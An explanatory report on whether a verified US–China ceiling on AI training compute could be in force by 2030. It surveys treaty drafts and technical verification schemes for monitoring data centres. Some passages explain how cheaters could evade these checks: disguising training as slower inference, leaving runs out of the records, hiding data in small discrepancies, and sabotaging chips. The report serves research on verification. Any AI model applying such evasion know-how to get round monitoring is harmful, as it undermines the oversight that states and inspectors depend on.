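# Could a Verified International Ceiling on AI Training Compute Be in Force by 2030?

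## What a training-compute ceiling is and what would count as one by 2030

A training-compute ceiling is a limit, agreed between states, on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. No such agreement exists. Several research and advocacy groups have proposed that the United States and China adopt one, with other states joining later, and that inspectors check whether both comply.

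Developers train a model by running a very large body of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and correcting those numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. Pre-training on general data comes first, and later stages, called post-training, fit the model to particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and a run of 10^24 FLOP contains a million billion billion of them. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures how fast a chip works.

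For most language models, total training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. *Estimation*, the methods guide of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Two are for the forward pass through the network, and four are for the backward pass, which works out the corrections. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

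### Why the proposals limit compute

Governments care about what a model can do, but developers learn that only after training it. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives this as the main reason for limiting FLOP instead of capability. A developer can estimate the training compute of a run before starting it, and outsiders who monitor the chips can check the figure. MIRI, which wants the development of superhuman AI halted until it can proceed safely, proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

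The hardware gives further reasons to limit compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that large-scale training needs so much equipment in one place that outsiders can monitor it more easily than data or algorithms. Chips are also physical goods that a state can withhold, while code can be copied freely. Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of them.

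A ceiling on training compute is useful only if compute is related to capability. Epoch AI in effect tested this relationship while trying to estimate the compute of training runs that developers keep secret. It fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, left out models whose compute it already knew, and tried to recover the missing figures from the scores alone. It reports an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Among models of similar date, then, scores do track compute, but much too loosely to enforce a limit, so whoever checks a ceiling has to look at the chips. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it was 1.5 × 10^25 against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on test scores would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

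The frontier has prominent exceptions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for the older GPT-4.5's. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, yet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If Epoch AI's figures are right, Grok 4's run was nearly eight times the size of GPT-4.5's. Better methods and data can evidently make up for a gap that large. MIRI concedes this and adds that nobody knows well how much capability comes from compute used in post-training or at inference. A ceiling in FLOP therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of capability.

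### From FLOP to chips

Inspectors will mostly check chips and how long they run, so any ceiling needs translating into those terms. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 9.89 × 10^14 for the H800, a variant with the same peak. Real training falls well short of that peak because chips wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%.

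At 40%, one H100 does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip gets through some 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips running for 90 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times as large, takes about 160,000 chips for the same period. At the rental price that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the smaller run costs $1 million to $2 million and the larger one roughly $500 million to $1 billion.

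These figures depend on the assumed utilisation. At 30%, the 29,000 chip-days rise to about 39,000, and at 50% they fall to about 23,000. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies that each chip runs at its full 16-bit speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would need about five years.

The number format matters as much. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the H100-equivalent, the unit for comparing the capacity of different chips, on that 8-bit speed. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. If a treaty did the same, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training at the same utilisation would reach the ceiling in about half the time, or with about half the chips.

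The 90 days are a convention, since developers can use fewer chips and train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training. An inspector can tell from a cluster's size how fast it can run, but needs a record of its use to determine how large a training run it has completed.

### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

The FLOP figures already in law are reporting thresholds, not ceilings. A developer is allowed to cross them but takes on duties by doing so.

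The European Union's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. Under the AI Act, in the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and therefore classify it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, links this notification rule to the fact that developers allocate compute long before a training run begins. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, using a delegated act rather than reopening the law.

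California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who deploys such a model must publish a transparency report and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not limit the size of the models developers may train. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses the same threshold and covers only developers who train models above it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

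The two laws in force also differ on which compute counts toward the total. A ceiling would have to define this much more strictly, because a developer near the limit would have a strong incentive to undercount. California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The European recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model).

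Experiments are a larger gap in a ceiling that applies to each final training run separately. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over similar periods. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, such a ceiling would not limit most research computing, including the experiments from which developers learn to get more out of a smaller run.

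### The largest known training runs

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for its predecessor, Grok-3, and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Under the conversion above, these runs and the thresholds compare as follows.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100s needed for 90 days |
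|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ceiling | 320 |
| 10^25 | EU reporting threshold | 3,200 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (estimate) | 6,800 |
| 10^26 | California's reporting threshold | 32,000 |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 (estimate) | 148,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (estimate) | 160,000 |

Estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range extends a factor of three either way for its most confident figures, and a factor of about 31 either way for those it calls speculative.

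The developers of the closed models of 2026 have not disclosed their parameters or training details. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none of them. Its *Our latest work* lists no new estimate of training compute among the publications of November and early December 2026, although one of those publications tests two such models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Informal estimates by outside commentators, based on the number of chips the companies probably had, put some of the 2026 models at about 10^27 FLOP, so the largest run may well have used more compute than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions used here, a site of that size could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used that much capacity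 for one run, and a negotiator choosing a ceiling today would have no reliable figure for the largest run.

### Five levels of outcome

"An agreement on AI" could mean anything from a meeting to a worldwide prohibition. Five levels separate the possibilities, each with its own test.

- **Level 1: dialogue.** The US and Chinese governments hold official talks about the risks of AI through a standing channel. No number of FLOP need come up.
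- **Level 2: a shared reporting threshold.** Both governments oblige their developers to declare training runs above the same number of FLOP, and pass the declarations to each other or to a common body.
- **Level 3: a signed ceiling without inspections.** Both have signed a text that forbids runs above a stated number of FLOP, but each has only the other's word, and its own intelligence services, to go by.
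- **Level 4: a ceiling in force with inspections.** The prohibition binds both states, and inspectors or monitoring devices that both accept are at work in the declared data centres of each.
- **Level 5: a near-global ceiling far below the 2026 frontier.** Almost every state with substantial computing capacity has joined, the limit is a small fraction of the largest runs of 2026 (10^24 FLOP is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's), and inspectors may also go to places that nobody has declared.

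A verified ceiling means Level 4 or above, in force between at least the United States and China by 31 December 2030.

The laws of the European Union and California reach none of these levels, because neither is based on an agreement between the United States and China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for the notification before granting access. This scheme would reach Level 2 if the United States and China both took part.

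Level 4 does not limit how high the ceiling can be. A limit of 10^28 FLOP, about twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4, would qualify if inspectors were enforcing it, even though it might not constrain anyone for a year or two. Identical national laws would not qualify if neither side could check the other's compliance, and neither would a voluntary pause by companies. An agreement that exempted military laboratories would also fail, because a ceiling must apply to every training run.

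### Signature, entry into force and inspections

Proposals and forecasts often refer to an agreement "by 2030" without specifying which of three dates is meant. A government that signs a treaty approves its text and signals that it intends to be bound. The obligations usually begin only when the treaty enters into force, after the parties have completed the steps the text requires. For a formal treaty, those steps include the consent of two-thirds of the Senate in the United States and a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in China. The two governments could avoid that delay with an executive agreement that takes effect on signature, but a later president could abandon it more easily.

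Inspections can begin later still. They need a list of declared data centres, rules of access, trained people, and equipment that neither side suspects the other of tampering with. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated verification built into chips would take a few years to develop and spread across enough of the world's computing capacity. Until then, it expects a scheme would have to use simpler means, such as self-reporting and audit records that are hard to falsify. An agreement could therefore be legally in force while the parties still had little to rely on beyond each other's declarations.

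Suppose the two presidents sign a ceiling in June 2029, it enters into force in September 2030, and the first inspectors enter a data centre in March 2031. Forecasts of a signed treaty and of a binding treaty by the end of 2030 would both be correct. A forecast of a verified ceiling by that date would be wrong by about three months, because the agreement would still be at Level 3.

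## Draft agreements: what their authors say a ceiling needs

Researchers, not governments, have written the most detailed accounts of how a ceiling would work. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty whose main provision was a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. It left the means of enforcement to later negotiation, and most of the work since then has been on how to enforce such a ban.

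A draft agreement can show whether a set of obligations is coherent, for example whether inspectors would have access to everything that a limit requires them to check, but it cannot show that the United States or China would sign. The three designs below are presented as proposals, not forecasts.

### MIRI's draft: a ceiling far below the frontier

MIRI's figure of 10^24 FLOP comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a complete draft agreement with a commentary on each article. Its purpose is to prevent anyone, for decades if necessary, from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

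The draft lets developers train without permission below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must declare the run beforehand and open its code and data to inspection. Training may start only when an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, approve it in writing, so each state could veto any medium-sized run in the other's territory. The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP. It counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve the total by training on 8-bit numbers.

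A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, and nobody can recall the published copies. The draft therefore lets people keep using old models and forbids only large modifications.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only on chips they know about. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, they would reach 10^22 in about a week. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training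 runs freely, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. The weak point is finding clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100.

The parties would track each new chip from fabrication to installation, halt production at any plant that monitors could not cover, and refuse sales to states outside the agreement. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, because secure remote monitoring probably needs another two to five years of development.

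The limits on research are the most unusual part of the draft. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a limit on compute alone would weaken each year. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. To check compliance, the two states would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to monitor, but they concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. In the United States, such a ban would also raise a constitutional question about free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons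 data as secret from the moment it is created, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is compatible with free speech.

The agreement's technical body could allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto them. Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. These data centres would not be exempt, so the draft meets that condition for a verified ceiling.

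The penalties rise from extra monitoring, through the surrender of hardware and sanctions, to what the draft calls protective actions. These can include pre-emptive measures, which it justifies by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, acts by consensus. It decides on penalties and must approve every challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that the host has to admit within 24 hours. Read literally, these rules would let either of the two states block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, so the formal penalties would work much better against other countries. Each of the two would then have to rely on its own countermeasures and its own intelligence services, which the other promises not to interfere with.

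Taiwan needs special treatment because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear law. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar declaration could open the chip factories to inspection without settling Taiwan's status. Without such an arrangement, the draft's trade rules, as written, would treat Taiwan as an outsider, with a presumption against selling it chipmaking machines, even though it is the main source of AI chips.

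The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several signs of that, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems do what people intend. They also foresee that a state might join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw, so the council could cap annual chip production and would have to approve transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between parties.

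### Plan A: continued development, then a pause

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In the scenario, actions by the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long such deals can hold, outlines a plan in which the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Development would continue under the agreement until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They would then pause work at the frontier until 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open.

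On this timetable, the freeze comes in 2035, more than four years after the end of 2030, and it freezes a level of capability rather than training compute. Plan A could be on schedule at the end of 2030, with a signed deal and inspectors at work, and still not amount to a verified ceiling unless the 2029 rules also banned training runs above a stated number of FLOP.

Plan A also treats compute and research in an unusual way. Readers who discussed it with its authors describe a world that builds many more data centres while deliberately holding back improvements in algorithms. One reader preferred to let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips, an approach this reader called Plan A*, and thought that heavy supply restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

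One argument for letting the stock of chips grow is AI Futures Project's warning, reported in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that if compute lies unused under an agreement, progress could be very fast once the agreement ends. But *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that more available compute would let a party that secretly resumed work during the pause reach and pass the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond.

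Open research is meant to help with trust as well as safety. If everyone can read the latest methods, neither government has to fear that the other has a secret one, and outsiders can judge whether a new model is safe. But the same methods also become available to states and groups outside the deal.

### The hardwired pause: limiting the chips themselves

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised it in the newspaper Mint. Under the proposal, states would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, rather than limit the number of operations in a training run. Factories would make inference-only chips instead.

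An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs and inference does not, such as those of the backward pass. In one version, the manufacturer builds the parameters of a single approved model into the chip. Such chips exist, but few customers want them while new models keep replacing old ones. A pause would remove that disadvantage.

States would first have to register existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training, then retire them as inference-only chips became available. During this transition, the hardwired pause would need much the same inspections as the other designs. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the world's capacity to train would later shrink and the pause would need fewer inspections. A state that wanted to restart training would have to manufacture new chips capable of it, which is slow and hard to hide.

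Fithian and Holliday told the science magazine Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years, depending on how fast training became more efficient. They expect cheating to be difficult because of the scale of training. Fithian estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those chips were H100s at 40% utilisation, the run used at least 4–6 × 10^26 FLOP, and faster chips would raise the figure. Anyone trying to exceed that in secret would have to pass off an enormous data centre as doing other work for months.

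The proposal allows for "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and open work. It also warns that a poor census of existing chips could undo the pause, and that the companies that own the approved models could become privileged monopolists.

### The designs compared

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
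| What it limits | Training runs, chip clusters and AI research | Frontier development, with training only at audited sites | Production and use of chips that can train models |
| At what number | 10^24 FLOP per run, or 10^23 for further training of old models | No FLOP figure: the pause begins at the level of top human experts | No new training-capable chips |
| Who must join | The United States and China first, then nearly all states | The United States and China | The United States and China, preferably with others |
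| What inspectors check | Chip factories, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, training code and data, researchers | Declared compute, chip counts, data centres | Chip factories, the register of old chips and how owners use them |
| What happens to a violator | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, protective actions | The other side answers the breakout and the race may resume | Loses the benefits of future cooperation |
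| How it ends | When development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after decades | Restart in 2040 | After about ten years, or longer if training efficiency improves slowly |

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder variant, a conditional AI safety treaty that would put models above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes could halt development if audits showed unacceptable risk. The threshold would start as a reporting requirement, which would be Level 2 on the scale used here if the United States and China both adopted it. It would become a prohibition only if the institutes used their power to halt development.

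### Conditions the designs share

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, one of them the MIRI draft. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of where chips are, and six track chip production. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because this is a small field. Aaron Scher is the first author of two of the eight proposals, and Miotti and Wasil, who wrote the 2023 draft, lead one each. Still, those proposals and the three designs above point to much the same requirements:

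1. The United States and China both take part, and both want the limit. Holliday says that the hardwired pause assumes two governments that wish to stop, provided each can be confident that the other is stopping too.
2. Each side declares its chips, including nearly all the large clusters that already exist. Tracking only new chips would leave today's stock available for a breakout.
3. The chip industry remains concentrated enough to monitor. The MIRI draft and the hardwired pause both depend on this. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, notes that a $400 million machine is much easier to trace than a $40,000 purchase.
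4. Foreign inspectors, or devices that both sides trust, get inside data centres.
5. People can go on using existing AI models. This greatly reduces the economic cost of the agreement and gives states a reason to join.
6. The parties have some answer to algorithmic progress. MIRI would ban the research, Plan A would slow it, and the hardwired pause would last only as long as efficiency gains allowed.

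AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that states could start without new technology, using only human inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. Inspections would be quick to set up, but they would expose far more commercial and military information than counting chips, so governments might find them harder to accept than the devices they would replace.

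Allowing people to use existing models also creates a difficulty, because a sufficiently capable model can be used to do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors would then need to screen users' prompts and the model's outputs on virtually all the relevant chips. Scher and colleagues thought this problem manageable because the models of August 2025 did not seem clearly able to advance AI research much on their own. That judgement is more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring would become harder the longer states waited.

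### Where the designs disagree

The largest disagreement is over how high to set the limit. The hardwired pause targets training that needs more than 100,000 chips, about 300 times as many as it would take to reach MIRI's limit in 90 days, so inspectors would have a far easier task. MIRI accepts the harder task because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and it wants a wide margin. A low ceiling also leaves more time if inspections fail, since a violator would start further behind. A verified ceiling can be set at any level, but if one is in force by 2030, it will more likely be near the frontier, where inspectors would not need to find every small cluster.

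The designs also differ on how many states must take part. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore regard an agreement between two states as a beginning and propose to bring in the rest by offering access to chips and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. Plan A and the hardwired pause also start from the two largest powers. A bilateral agreement would be enough for a ceiling to count as in force by 2030, though by MIRI's estimate it would need more members soon afterwards.

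One country could also start alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States. The first, which the group calls a stopgap, is a temporary pause that could, for example, require companies to use all their compute for inference. Holliday thinks an American pause might interest China in a joint one, but the ten-year figure for the hardwired pause assumes that both countries are parties to it.

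### Whether a checkable deal is an acceptable one

One objection to Plan A is that the two governments might not accept a deal just because they could verify it. Counting chips and auditing data centres would show each government whether the other was complying, but would not give either a reason to accept the losses from limiting its own AI training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their own, stricter draft, the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would bear costs.

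AI Futures Project replies that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction, though it considers the plan "plausible enough to aim for". That fairly describes the plan's purpose but largely concedes the objection about its likelihood. Eichengreen and his co-authors likewise call the hardwired pause feasible and sustainable, but admit that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience for it. Asked what would be hardest, Holliday named political willingness. Fithian makes a narrower and stronger case for verification, arguing that rivals who both want an agreement still cannot make one unless each can prove it is keeping its side. Verification removes that obstacle but does not create the wish for an agreement.

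Other critics reject Plan A as too weak. In the discussion of the announcement, one commenter argued that researchers may discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which controls on large data centres would not stop. This critic wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI methods and access limited to people with security clearances. Another commenter objected that if only the American and Chinese governments held such a method, each could use it without the other knowing.

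One of Plan A's authors defended it on the grounds that it already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. The author added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were the political will and a way to limit that harm. The scenario also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which could delay superintelligence for more than 25 years. The same author called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". But Plan S would require more of both governments, so getting them to accept it would be even harder.

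## Technical studies: checking how declared chips are used

All three designs send inspectors into declared data centres to establish that nobody used the chips for a training run above the ceiling. This is hard because training and inference consist largely of the same arithmetic, and a chip keeps no lasting record of its calculations unless someone makes it do so. An owner could resolve the question by showing inspectors its code, data and model parameters, but those are the secrets that rival states most want to protect. The inspectors therefore need evidence that convincingly shows how the chips were used and reveals little else.

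Most of the work on this problem is still theoretical. Such work can show whether a method has obvious gaps, but only tests against skilled attackers can show whether it would withstand a state that wanted to cheat.

### Four checks and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four checks. Their study is a working paper from the American research institute RAND and has not yet gone through peer review. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

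- the owner did what it declared, so that a model really came from the stated data, code and amount of compute;
- the declared work obeys the rules;
- the owner left no large use of its declared chips out of the records;
- the state has no hidden data centres, a problem for the next section.

A cheat will target the weakest check. Checking an accurate record of chip use against a ceiling only requires adding up the compute. Making sure the record is true and complete is harder, because a cheat at a declared site would either record the forbidden training run as something else or leave it out.

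The paper proposes six layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Each layer could in principle support all four checks on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once.

The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the scheme would suit a ceiling near the frontier. It would not cover a run at MIRI's limit, which needs only a few hundred chips. Baker and colleagues warn that checking smaller uses would require more precise and more intrusive methods.

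### Counting chips and admitting inspectors

In the simplest method, inspectors count the chips in a building against a register, install cameras, and watch the entrances jointly with the owner. This detects chips that someone adds, removes or swaps, and it reveals the site's location, size and layout. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI catalogue of dozens of methods, estimates that chip counts could be ready in less than a year, and that seals showing whether anyone has opened a chip's enclosure could be ready in one to five years.

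Counting a site's chips gives only an upper limit on the computation it could have done. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips, rather than exempt them from further checks because their counts are low.

Inspectors could also read the code that the chips are running, though they might struggle to be sure they were shown the right code. To limit leaks of secrets, they could live at the site and have little contact with their own government.

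One compromise gives inspectors only brief access to the code. They read the code of one approved job while recording its power use and network traffic, and afterwards check only that the site's readings still match. Without that initial inspection, an owner could disguise training as inference by running it perhaps 20% more slowly, a delay that a state could easily tolerate. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take less than two years to develop. They argue more generally that giving inspectors more access can make up for immature technology, though it also exposes more secrets.

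### Committing to a record and re-running a sample

The most detailed plan for avoiding that drawback is the reference architecture in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working draft that invites corrections.

1. A splitter copies the light in the optical fibres that connect a group of servers to the outside. A device called a network tap reads the copy.
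2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code that anyone can recompute from the original data but that does not reveal them. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the data and cannot alter them later without producing a different hash.
3. Inspectors pick hashes at random, days or months afterwards. The owner has to supply the matching data, the model and the settings to an isolated room inside the same data centre.
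4. Computers in that room check the data against the hashes and repeat the calculation. If everything matches and the work was permitted, only a short confirmation leaves the room.

The method detects false entries in the records and also traffic that no declared job explains. It is meant to reveal only the hashes and the verdict, but that depends on whether the computers in the room can be trusted. Neither side can fully trust a complex chip made by the other. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore uses at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the sets receive the same inputs, and their outputs must match before any answer leaves the room. Both sides then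 need to trust only simple parts that they can examine, such as fibre splitters and one-way links.

Parts of this system exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to tap and record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But no one has yet built the proposed combination of an isolated audit room and taps that mutually distrustful parties can check. Cankaya's design targets, which are therefore untested, are a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that states could install in weeks or months.

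The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model while exchanging little more than text with the outside, so their external link carries a manageable amount of traffic to tap. Training uses far more chips, which exchange huge volumes of data with one another, so taps would have to surround the whole cluster or read its much faster internal links. A ceiling that permits training below the limit would need one of these two arrangements at every site where developers train large models.

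### How many re-runs are enough

Inspectors can repeat only a tiny part of a data centre's work, but a random sample is surprisingly powerful. Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded work is illicit and that re-running an illicit item always exposes it. One random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one item is therefore:

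1 − (1 − f)^n

If the illicit share f is 1%, n = 300 checks have about a 95% chance of detecting at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300), and 100 checks have a 63% chance. If the illicit share falls to 0.1%, 300 checks have a 26% chance, and inspectors need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

The formula uses the illicit share of the work, not the size of the site. That share depends on how large a run the ceiling forbids. The data centre at New Carlisle could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If it were fully occupied and inspectors sampled equal units of its work, they would need the following numbers of re-runs.

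| Hidden training run (FLOP) | Share of the site's work | Re-runs for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26, the size of Grok 4's | 25% | 11 |
| 10^26 | 5% | 59 |
| 10^25 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 10^24, MIRI's ceiling | 0.05% | about 6,000 |

Even the last figure is small compared with the roughly 17 billion requests a day that Cankaya assumes for a fleet of 200,000 chips. Sampling could therefore support a high ceiling easily and a low one with more effort, but only if the records cover all the work, because unrecorded runs cannot be sampled.

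Small samples also make zero-knowledge proofs more plausible, though they require a lot of computation. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation was done as stated, without revealing the private data used. Inspectors would then not need the isolated room. Researchers took 803 seconds on one chip to produce a proof for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that, at that rate, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's inference broke the rules. However, frontier models are much larger, and current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they improve.

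### False alarms and calculations that do not repeat

The 95% figure also holds only if honest work always passes. If honest items failed by accident 1% of the time, an audit of 300 items at a compliant site would have a 95% chance of raising an alarm, the same as at a site where 1% of the work is illicit and honest work never fails. At an accidental failure rate of 0.1%, about a quarter of audits at compliant sites would still raise an alarm. Keeping false alarms to one audit in a hundred would require an accidental failure rate of no more than about 1 in 30,000.

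Repeating an AI calculation can give a slightly different result because chips round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the model is spread over several chips, and the number of requests in each batch. An honest owner could therefore supply the right model and input and still get a mismatch.

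Inspectors could accept near matches, but then some illicit work would pass. If each re-run exposed an illicit item only half the time, 300 checks at f = 1% would catch at least one 78% of the time, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to reach 95%. An owner could also hide information in the traffic by disguising it as small unexplained differences.

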